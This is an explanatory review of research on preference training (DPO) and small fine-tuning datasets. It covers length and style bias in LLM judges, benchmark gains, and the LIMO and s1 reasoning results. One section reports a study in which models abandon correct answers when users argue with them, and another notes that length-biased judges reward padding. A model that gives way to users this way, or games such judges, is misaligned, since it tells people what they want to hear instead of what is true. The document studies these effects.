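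Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may associate a longer wait with more careful thinking. Few people would have listed loading time as a style feature, which is a reason to doubt that any such list is complete.

### Raw and corrected gains from DPO

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, directly measured how much of DPO's gain depends on length. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in 200-word ranges, up to 1,000 words. They then compared each model answer with a reference in the same range, so they didn't need a regression to correct for length. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open chat model, before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

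| Model | Average words, before → after DPO | Raw win rate, before → after | Length-matched win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| TÜLU 2 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| TÜLU 2 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

All three models still improved when length was held equal. In percentage points, the length-matched gains were 68%, 79% and 84% as large as the raw ones. These figures understate the effect of length because the models started from higher win rates in the matched comparison, where the same number of points is a smaller relative gain. DPO more than doubled the raw win rates but raised the matched ones by 55–64%. On the log-odds scale that the regressions use, between half and two-thirds of the gain remained.

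The length ranges are also wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one, so matching removes most but not all of the length difference.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 provides more pairs of raw and corrected win rates. It lists only finished models, so it can't show what each one gained from training. The table below compares two open models with two commercial ones. The leaderboard compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, which averaged 2,049 characters. KTO is a variant of DPO.

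| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16 answers) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% |

The two open models beat Claude 3 Opus on raw win rate but were about ten points behind it after the correction. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that dropped furthest were mostly open models with preference training. They suspect that developers had, knowingly or not, been tuning their models to AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers.

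Neither set of results includes the size of the preference data, so neither can serve as evidence about small preference datasets in particular. Paired figures for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 pairs are hard to find.

### Judges that care more about tone than facts

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that length is not the only influence on LLM judges' preferences, so a length-controlled win rate may not be a reasonable measure of quality. The study used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. It also had the judge rate each answer for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

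Across models, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999). The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This suggests that the overall score may reflect style, but the same judge gave all the ratings, so good content may also have raised an answer's style rating.

The next experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the answers themselves. They took the answers of their best model, altered them in one way at a time, and measured how much of its score the model lost:

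- Changing one important fact in each answer cost it 13%.
- Making the wording repetitive and bland cost 8%.
- Compressing the answers as much as possible cost 63%.
- Making the tone sarcastic cost 96%.

The researchers told the model that rewrote the text not to change or remove any factual claims, so the compressed answers should have contained roughly the same facts as the originals. Yet they fared far worse than answers with a serious error. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a sarcastic tone affects every sentence and a wrong fact affects only one. Even so, someone looking for medical or legal advice would probably prefer a rude answer to a wrong one.

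Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into about 152,000 questions with known answers. They used it to test three versions of Llama-3-8B, each with different SFT data, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 preference pairs.

| SFT data before DPO | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
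|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix (330,000 examples) | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie (450,000 examples) | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat (200,000 examples) | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

After DPO, all three models scored higher with the judge and slightly lower on knowledge. Changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model's safety score rose by five points, a clear improvement, so DPO changed more than style in that case.

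The judge's scores in this table aren't length-controlled, and some of the gains would probably shrink if they were. But the experiment shows that a large gain in judge scores can come with no gain in knowledge. The team didn't try other preference sets, and expected that a larger one might give quite different results.

### Reversing which answer is longer

Regressions can only estimate what would happen if answers had different lengths. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, with practising lawyers as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The prompts asked for work that was excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects.

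The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so they might have been choosing partly by length.

To separate the two, the researchers kept the excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the rewrite was meant to have 2,800. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker answer more often than not.

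Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide up the original advantage. Suppose that being longer helps the excellent answer by $L$ points, that being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and that its other merits are worth $Q$ points in both cases:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L,\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

Solving gives $L$ = 13.3 and $Q$ = 7.0. With equal lengths, the excellent answers would win about 57% of the time, and about two-thirds of their original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers. The 95% interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the remaining advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about as large as the share associated with length.

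The calculation also assumes that only the length changed, which is doubtful. A legal memo with 1,600 more words may cover points that the first version missed, and part of the drop would then reflect better content. If some of the added words are padding, the method would overstate the excellent answer's other merits.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better answer 64.0% of the time when the two answers differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than about 960 words. This suggests that the lawyers weren't simply rewarding extra words. If length affected their choices, which answer was longer seems to have mattered more than how much longer it was.

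Yang and colleagues compared answers from one model under different prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure the effects of preference training. It does show that using experts as judges isn't enough to remove the influence of length. The judges were lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, and reversing which answers were longer still reversed their overall preference.

### When length is part of the quality

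The main objection to length control is that a longer answer may be longer because it's better. The correct answer to the invented pencil problem is longer because it accounts for the last two pupils. If training teaches a model to check for leftovers, its answers will become both longer and more accurate. A regression could then attribute some of the improvement to length and subtract it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for features such as step-by-step reasoning, which can both improve an answer and lengthen it.

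Hu and colleagues argue that judges reward the information in a long answer rather than its length. When they repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. They also prompted GPT-4 to give detailed, relevant and logical answers, and compared these with ordinary GPT-4 answers using human judgments, raw win rates and length-controlled win rates.

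| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw win rate, LLM judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate every time. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact isn't reliable. This table alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the people judged the answers at their actual lengths, while the correction is meant to estimate how the answers would do at equal lengths.

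Hu and colleagues also had people compare answers of similar length, which is a better check than the correction. People still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time. The correction had put that figure at 49.4%, so it seems to have removed a real advantage as well as the effect of length. However, the rival answers may have been weaker than usual, because GPT-4 had to write them to a fixed word range. For answers that were only detailed, the two methods gave similar figures, 56.0% from people and 54.1% from the correction.

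Length control can also leave other effects of style in the measured gain. AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for bold text or lists, although Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly prefers both. Arena's version adjusts for those features but not for tone, and no set of controls covers everything that makes an answer sound competent. One important omission is confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

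These two errors work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from a corrected win rate alone which is larger. The correction is still useful. If a model wins 61% of comparisons before it and 50% after, the results are no evidence of anything beyond longer answers, and claiming more would require another test.

### What a surviving gain proves

If a gain remains after evaluators control for features such as length and format, judges probably prefer the new answers for some other reason. The TÜLU 2 results are decent evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that preference training only makes answers longer, because the gain remained at all three model sizes under direct matching.

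A gain that remains when length and format are held equal could come from more accurate answers, better-chosen content, or a friendlier and more confident tone, so it doesn't prove that the model has become more competent. Judges can also prefer wrong answers to right ones, as GPT-4o did on grade-school maths in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment.

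## Do preference pairs raise scores on maths, knowledge and coding tests?

Tests with answer keys don't rely on judges, who may prefer wrong answers. Preference datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs do raise scores on these tests. They can add several points in maths, coding and instruction following, though usually less in general knowledge. The gains are mostly much smaller with about 10,000 pairs, and there is very little evidence on smaller datasets.

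### Five datasets, one training recipe

The most useful comparison comes from Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They gave two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the same SFT, and then used DPO to train copies of each on five public datasets. The training settings stayed the same throughout. The datasets were:

- **HelpSteer:** 10,681 prompts whose answers have human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The team turned the ratings into pairs.
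- **ORPO:** 44,218 pairs from several public sources. About 29% are maths.
- **Code-Preference-Pairs:** more than 55,000 pairs. The chosen answer is working code with comments, and the rejected one is a version with deliberate bugs.
- **UltraFeedback:** pairs for more than 60,000 prompts, based on GPT-4's ratings.
- **TuluDPO:** 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback.

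Even HelpSteer is slightly too big to count as a small preference dataset. These are the Llama model's scores, in percent:

| Test | Before DPO | HelpSteer | ORPO | Code pairs | UltraFeedback | TuluDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.30 | 62.04 | 62.31 | 59.96 | 62.53 | 63.47 |
| GSM8K | 76.19 | 76.88 | 81.96 | 76.35 | 78.47 | 79.48 |
| MATH | 12.08 | 14.88 | 20.39 | 15.11 | 18.81 | 22.66 |
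| IFEval | 72.45 | 73.93 | 71.65 | 69.90 | 71.59 | 80.35 |
| HumanEval | 57.93 | 59.15 | 64.63 | 70.68 | 61.59 | 67.24 |
| HumanEval+ | 43.29 | 42.93 | 41.63 | 50.61 | 42.49 | 46.36 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.09 | 50.44 | 52.09 | 50.16 | 51.39 | 53.96 |

Training on HelpSteer barely raised scores. The 0.69-point rise on GSM8K is nine more correct answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The 2.8-point rise on MATH is the only result that stands out. Training on TuluDPO added more than ten points on MATH and almost eight on IFEval, but only about one on MMLU.

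The Qwen model shows a similar pattern. HelpSteer raised its average by 0.5 points and TuluDPO by 3.0, while none of the five datasets changed MMLU scores by as much as a point. So even the largest dataset improved the models' maths and instruction following much more than their general knowledge.

The coding results depend on how strictly the tests check the code. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but runs many more tests on each solution. ORPO raised the Llama model's HumanEval score by almost seven points but lowered its HumanEval+ score by nearly two, so the extra solutions apparently weren't robust. The code pairs raised both scores by a lot. Comments in the code can't explain those gains, because they don't affect whether a program passes the tests.

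A single test score can be misleading. Training on the code pairs raised the Llama model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, from 46.84 to 56.15, almost as much as TuluDPO did. It's hard to see how practice with buggy code could teach a model that a common belief is false. The same training also lowered the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05. TruthfulQA scores after training on UltraFeedback are also hard to interpret, because some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA itself.

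### Is it the size or the content?

TuluDPO is about 25 times as large as HelpSteer and raised test scores far more. HelpSteer's 10,000 pairs may be too few, but three other differences could also explain its weak result. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with an independent reward model, the two answers in a HelpSteer pair usually got similar scores, so the language model had less to learn from. They also found that 35% of HelpSteer's prompts were of average quality or worse. Finally, with the same training settings, HelpSteer presumably gives the model about 25 times fewer updates.

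Content matters when datasets are roughly equal in size. The three middle datasets each have between 44,000 and somewhat over 60,000 pairs or prompts, yet the Llama model's scores after training range from 15% to 20% on MATH and from 62% to 71% on HumanEval. Training on the code pairs gave the best results on code and the worst on maths. ORPO also beat TuluDPO on GSM8K with a sixth of the data.

Djuhera and colleagues suspect that in maths the absolute number of examples matters more than their share of the dataset. By their main count, TuluDPO is 17% maths, which would be about 46,000 pairs compared with ORPO's 13,000. But another breakdown in the same paper gives 5.3%, or about 14,500 pairs, only slightly more than ORPO. On that count, the number of maths pairs can't explain much of the difference between the two.

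The team also found that a smaller dataset can beat a larger one. In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. The team discarded the pairs where it disagreed, along with most of the poor prompts and duplicates, and combined the rest into a set of 190,000 pairs called UltraMix. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but it raised the Llama model's average score to 56.04, compared with 53.96 for TuluDPO. The Qwen model scored 49.55% on MATH after training on UltraMix and 43.13% after TuluDPO.

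The study comes closest to measuring the effect of a few thousand pairs in the last step of building UltraMix. The team added 3,000 pairs, mostly requests for information and reasoning questions, to a version with 187,000. Scores rose on nearly every test, and Llama's MATH score went from 22.03% to 23.56%. These gains are surprisingly broad for 1.6% of the data and might be ordinary variation between training runs.

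Comparing five datasets with different contents can't isolate the effect of size. That would require training on random subsets of a single dataset, for example 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, and holding the number of updates constant in one version of the experiment.

### How a maths score can rise without better reasoning

The code pairs contain no maths problems, but they raised the Llama model's MATH score by three points, about as much as HelpSteer did (2.8 points). Practice with code may help with maths, or almost any round of DPO may change how this model writes its answers in a way that happens to suit the test. The code pairs raised the Qwen model's MATH score by only 0.1 points, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

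Part of a score gain may come from answers that are easier for the grader to find or that no longer run into the length limit. For example, a grader that takes the last number in the text would mark "The teacher needs 5 packs, which gives her 60 pencils" wrong when the correct answer is 5.

Showing more working can also raise a score, because the model really does get more final answers right. But if the old model does just as well when told to show its working, the training has only made the new one do by default what the old one could already do.

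A fair test would therefore give the old model every advantage that doesn't require training:

1. Tell both models to write out their working and to end with the answer in a fixed form.
2. Allow both the same generous length limit.
3. Use a grader that recognises the correct final answer however the model writes it.
4. If the new model still wins, give the old one many tries at the problems that only the new one solved.

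If the old model catches up at step 3, the pairs taught layout or a habit of showing work. If it catches up only at step 4, the pairs made the model more reliable at reasoning it could already do. A complementary test would be to train on pairs of answers that both show their working, have the same length and layout, and differ only in whether they are correct.

Djuhera and colleagues' maths tests partly separate competence from answer layout, because they put four or five solved examples before each question. The starting model therefore has the expected layout in its prompt. Layout alone is unlikely to explain a gain of ten points on MATH, but it could still explain a gain of two or three.

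### Learning from the answers of weaker models

Geng and colleagues found that preference pairs can improve a model's reasoning even when the chosen answers come from a model that reasons no better. Their experiment with bold headings had shown that a model can go far beyond its training answers in style, so they looked for the same effect on benchmarks.

In a controlled version, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so no chosen answer could be better than what the model already wrote. Its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2.

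The reversed pairs contain exactly the same text, so if DPO helped merely by training the model on these prompts, reversing the labels should have helped as well. But the effect is small. On GSM8K, training in the two directions led to scores of 84.2% and 83.4%, a difference of about ten problems. The average also isn't purely a measure of correct answers, because one of the eight tests, AlpacaEval, relies on an LLM judge.

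The gains were much larger when Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with SFT but no preference training. They built three datasets of 264,806 pairs each, in which a small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer. They compared the results with the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge.

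| Preference data | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | HumanEval+ | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 66.1 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 67.4 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 68.8 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 69.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 69.8 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 63.0 |

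On average, the small models were weaker than the trained model or about equal to it, but Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B were better at MATH. They score 63.1% and 41.6%, while the trained model started at 31.2%. Its rise to about 40% therefore doesn't show that a model can learn from answers worse than its own.

GSM8K is a clearer case, because simply copying the chosen answers couldn't have produced the gains. The model being trained started at 76.0%. Its score rose to 79.8% after training on answers from Qwen 1.5B, which solves only 66.2% of the problems, and to 81.5% after training on answers from Llama 3B, which solves 75.7%.

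The 11-test average also makes the method look a little better than it is. In the best run, over a third of the increase in that average came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The other ten tests still rose substantially, by about 4.4 points on average.

Length is an unlikely explanation, because the chosen answers in the best dataset were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens compared with 777. A habit of showing work is more plausible. In some pairs that Geng and colleagues read, only the chosen answer was correct. In others, the chosen answer gave more detail, or it worked through the problem while the rejected one stated just the result. Pairs of the last kind could raise maths scores without teaching the model any new maths. Geng and colleagues ran the reversal test only in the smaller experiment, and reversing these pairs wouldn't settle the question, since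 it would also reverse the preference for showing work.

The gain from preference training depends on the set-up, so a gain measured in one study is a poor guide to what someone else will get. In both studies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on Tülu's demonstrations scored about 76% on GSM8K before preference training. Training on Tülu's pairs then raised the score by 3.3 points in Djuhera and colleagues' study and by 8.2 in Geng and colleagues'. On MATH, even the starting scores differed, at 12.08% and 31.2%, probably because Djuhera and colleagues used the leaderboard version, which contains only the hardest problems.

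### Good chosen answers or a big gap?

Geng and colleagues argue that the difference in quality between the two answers matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance hardly changed. Improving the chosen answers raised performance consistently, even when they held the difference in quality constant.

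Their theory starts from the ideal result of DPO. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer becomes more likely if it appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model just reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen answers.

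But their own formula allows that when the rejected answers are worse than the model's. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, while the chosen answers are correct 50% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. With β at 1, the chosen-to-rejected ratio is 50/40 for correct answers and 50/60 for wrong ones. Multiplying these by the model's 60% and 40% gives 0.75 and 0.33, so the trained model answers correctly about 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal result is 99%. Real training falls far short of that, as the modest benchmark gains show. Still, the formula is consistent with Geng and colleagues' conclusion that a model can learn from answers worse than its own.

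Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. This would practically rule out new capabilities if it applied to real models, but the proof assumes that training on one answer can't affect another. In a real model, all answers depend on the same weights, which is how a model trained on answers with two or three headings came to write 81 headings.

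Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. A larger gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers improved benchmark scores until it reached about 0.55 points, then made little difference. Better chosen answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. These findings can be reconciled with Pan and colleagues' experiment. Changing the rejected answers in their pairs should do little if the gaps were already large, and improving the chosen answers should help if some were worse than the model's own.

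Neither rule always works. In Geng and colleagues' study, pairing answers from the largest Qwen model with answers from the second or third largest made the Tülu model worse than it was before DPO, although the chosen answers were excellent. The probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, and the researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour along with the rejected answers.

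Djuhera and colleagues found that keeping only the HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest differences in reward lowered the Llama model's average score by about a point, while keeping the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label raised it by 0.7. The first filter discarded about 60% of the pairs, so the loss of data may explain some of the drop.

Developers have since applied the idea of a large gap to reasoning models. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 150,000 pairs that contrasted reasoning from Qwen3-32B with reasoning from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The model's MATH score had almost no room to improve and rose from 94.67% to 94.92%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, rose from 48.74% to 53.39%, and its MMLU score rose by about a point.

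IFEval, however, fell from 81.51% to 77.08%. The report lists nearly the same drop between the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-3-7B, another open model. TuluDPO had the opposite effect on the older Llama and Qwen models, so one can't assume preference training helps a model follow instructions.

Liu and colleagues also found that their first attempt at DPO made the model less accurate. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The usual mechanism for spreading the load across sub-networks was changing which ones the model used. DPO worked once they switched that mechanism off, so whether benchmark scores rose or fell depended on a setting unrelated to the preference pairs.

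### What a few thousand pairs can do

Very little of this evidence concerns small preference datasets. HelpSteer has just over 10,000 prompts, and most of the other datasets have between 44,000 and 273,000 pairs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter tested different training budgets, including small sets of pairs, and found that in maths even 10,000 pairs hardly improved accuracy unless the model had some SFT first. Few other experiments both vary the number of pairs and report scores on tests with right answers.

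*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop models from abandoning correct answers when a user argues with them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer politely resists a misleading argument. A second dataset also included pairs in which the model accepts a valid correction. They then tested the model on 650 new questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 472 from SALAD-Bench, a multiple-choice test about safety.

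| Training pairs | MMLU-Pro accuracy | SALAD-Bench accuracy | Gives up a correct MMLU-Pro answer | Accepts a valid MMLU-Pro correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 72.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 5,404 (resist only) | 37.1% | 84.1% | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| 10,764 (resist only) | 35.9% | 88.4% | 24.2% | 50.2% |
| 25,610 (resist only) | 36.5% | 90.0% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| 10,234 (resist and accept) | 37.1% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 96.5% |
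| 48,332 (resist and accept) | 37.5% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

The accuracy figures were measured before any argument, and the last two columns show the results after three rounds of argument. Knowledge accuracy stayed flat at every dataset size, and the change from 37.4% to 37.1% is a difference of two questions. But behaviour changed a lot with only 5,404 pairs, and safety accuracy rose by 12 points. Each safety question has one safe option, which is the correct answer, and the training data included other questions from the same test, so the model may have learned to pick the cautious option.

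The experiment also shows that a score can rise without any gain in knowledge. After three rounds of misleading arguments, the original model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 1.25%, while the model trained on 25,610 resist-only pairs reached 34.07%. The trained model also rejected most valid corrections, so it had mainly become less likely to change its answers, rather than better at judging arguments.

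Tan and colleagues' experiment shows that a dataset of 5,404 pairs can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its knowledge. It isn't a fair test of whether a few thousand pairs can teach knowledge, because the team wasn't trying to do that. The pairs came from only 236 questions, and just 238 pairs rewarded a correct answer to a fresh question. The team also trained only a small set of added weights.

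Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used much smaller sets of 65, 97 and 325 pairs. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. In each pair, the original lines were the chosen answer and the model's own attempt was the rejected one. The score measures how closely the text overlaps with the original, so it can't show whether the pairs improved accuracy.

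Feng and Yang's other task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, does have right answers, but it used 283,011 training examples. DPO after SFT raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05% in single runs. Each preference pair set the correct label against the wrong one, so DPO used the same information as SFT.

The strongest evidence that about 10,000 pairs can raise scores comes from an older method that targets individual steps of reasoning. In *Step-DPO* (2024), Lai, Tian and colleagues built pairs in which both answers share the same problem and correct steps so far, but differ in the next step. For the pencil problem, both answers might begin "Four packs contain 48 pencils". The chosen answer would continue with "so two pupils still need one", and the rejected answer with "so four packs are enough". Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly three percentage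 points in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

That is about the same gain as the much smaller Llama model got from HelpSteer, but the Step-DPO gain is easier to attribute to reasoning. The two answers in each Step-DPO pair have the same opening and usually a similar layout, so they differ mainly in whether the next step is right. The trained models could still have gained some points by laying out their answers differently. A three-point gain on MATH is also too small to tell whether they solved problems that the original models couldn't solve in many tries.

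## Can a thousand examples teach a model to reason?

The most striking results from tiny datasets come from maths. In early 2025, two teams each trained the same chat model on about a thousand worked solutions. This raised the share of problems it solved in a hard competition from about a quarter or less to half or more. A third team trained a smaller model on a single problem and got nearly the same gain as from training on 1,209 problems.

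Two of these teams used demonstrations, and the third used reinforcement learning, in which a program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. None used preference pairs, which train a model differently from either method, so these studies can show how little data a gain in reasoning may need, but not that a thousand preference pairs would produce the same gain. The reinforcement-learning results are the closer comparison because that training, like DPO, raises and lowers the probability of whole answers.

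### About a thousand worked solutions

Both demonstration studies started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered tens of millions of maths problems down to 2,125. They dropped every problem that a small maths model solved within four tries, then kept only those that a stronger reasoning model solved in one to three of 32 tries. DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models wrote solutions, and the team trained a model on the 800 with the highest quality scores.

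In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They filtered the set for quality, difficulty and variety until 1,000 examples remained. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

| | LIMO (800 examples) | s1 (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 16.5% → 63.3% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
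| MATH-500 | 79.4% → 95.6% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science questions) | 48.0% → 70.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% |

The two teams report AIME scores ten points apart for the same starting model. That gap is only three problems out of 30, and the teams sampled answers differently, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. But LIMO's rise from about five problems solved to 19 is far too large to be due to chance.

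The starting model could have seen the AIME 2024 problems in pretraining, since the exam took place months before the model's release. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, also reports results on AIME 2025, which didn't exist when Alibaba built the starting model. The first version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6% on that exam and 57.1% on the 2024 one. Leaked problems may have raised the 2024 score a little, or the 2025 exam may have been harder, but leakage can't explain most of the result.

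### Which examples mattered

Training on harder problems worked better. Ye and colleagues trained models on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 points higher than the model trained on the easiest set. Past AIME problems resemble the test, but the same model also scored 91.2% on MATH-500 without training on any problems from MATH.

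Each additional example helped less as LIMO's training set grew. The model's AIME score was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Training the same model on 100,000 solutions from a public maths collection cut its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%, while LIMO's 800 examples raised it to 78.1%.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their 1,000 examples with other selections from the same pool:

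| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" concludes that careful selection of training examples is important. On AIME, the model trained on the selected thousand solved only four more problems than the one trained on a random thousand. On MATH-500, the models trained on different selections scored within 2.4 points of each other, and even the one trained on the random thousand beat the starting model by more than six points. The stronger finding is that training on 58,000 more examples improved results very little.

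The model's earlier training mattered at least as much as the choice of examples. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 800 solutions, and it scored 9.2% on AIME and about 65% on MATH-500. They attribute the gap to more and better maths and code in the newer model's pretraining. The two chat models also had different post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Size mattered too, as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored only 2.5% on AIME after the same training.

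This makes sense if the solutions mostly teach the model how to work through a problem. An instruction like "use the quadratic formula here, then check the roots" helps only a model that already knows the formula. Eight hundred solutions can't cover all the algebra, geometry and number theory that AIME requires.

### Why a long solution contains more than style

LIMO's measure of quality makes style and competence hard to separate, because a program could compute it without understanding any maths. A solution's length counted for 30% of the score, and the rest depended on how often the solution used words such as "check" and "verify", "perhaps" and "might", or "therefore" and "since".

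Yet the score predicted which solutions were worth training on. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions and used the score to sort the solutions into five levels. Accuracy on AIME and MATH-500 was highest for the models trained on the top level and fell with each level below it. All the solutions were correct, so features that look like pure style affected how many new problems the model got right.

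This is probably because these words usually come with a piece of reasoning. In the pencil problem, a long solution might include "Let me check. Four packs contain 48 pencils, so two pupils have none." Deleting "Let me check" would change only the tone, but deleting the calculation after it could leave the answer at 4. A model picks up a useful habit, rather than just a style, if it learns to do the check as well as write the phrase.

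Muennighoff and colleagues showed that adding one word can lead a model to correct its answer. When their model was about to stop reasoning, they sometimes kept it going by adding "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it counted again and got three. The method also raised the model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but I find the example more convincing because that increase is only two more problems.

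Length alone doesn't help. When the same team sampled answers repeatedly until one fit within a chosen length limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suspect that long answers often come from the model taking a wrong turn and having to go back. Training on the 1,000 longest examples also worked less well overall than training on the selected set.

The solutions didn't have to be right. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, and the team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to capture the process of reasoning. The model evidently learned something from these examples besides their final answers.

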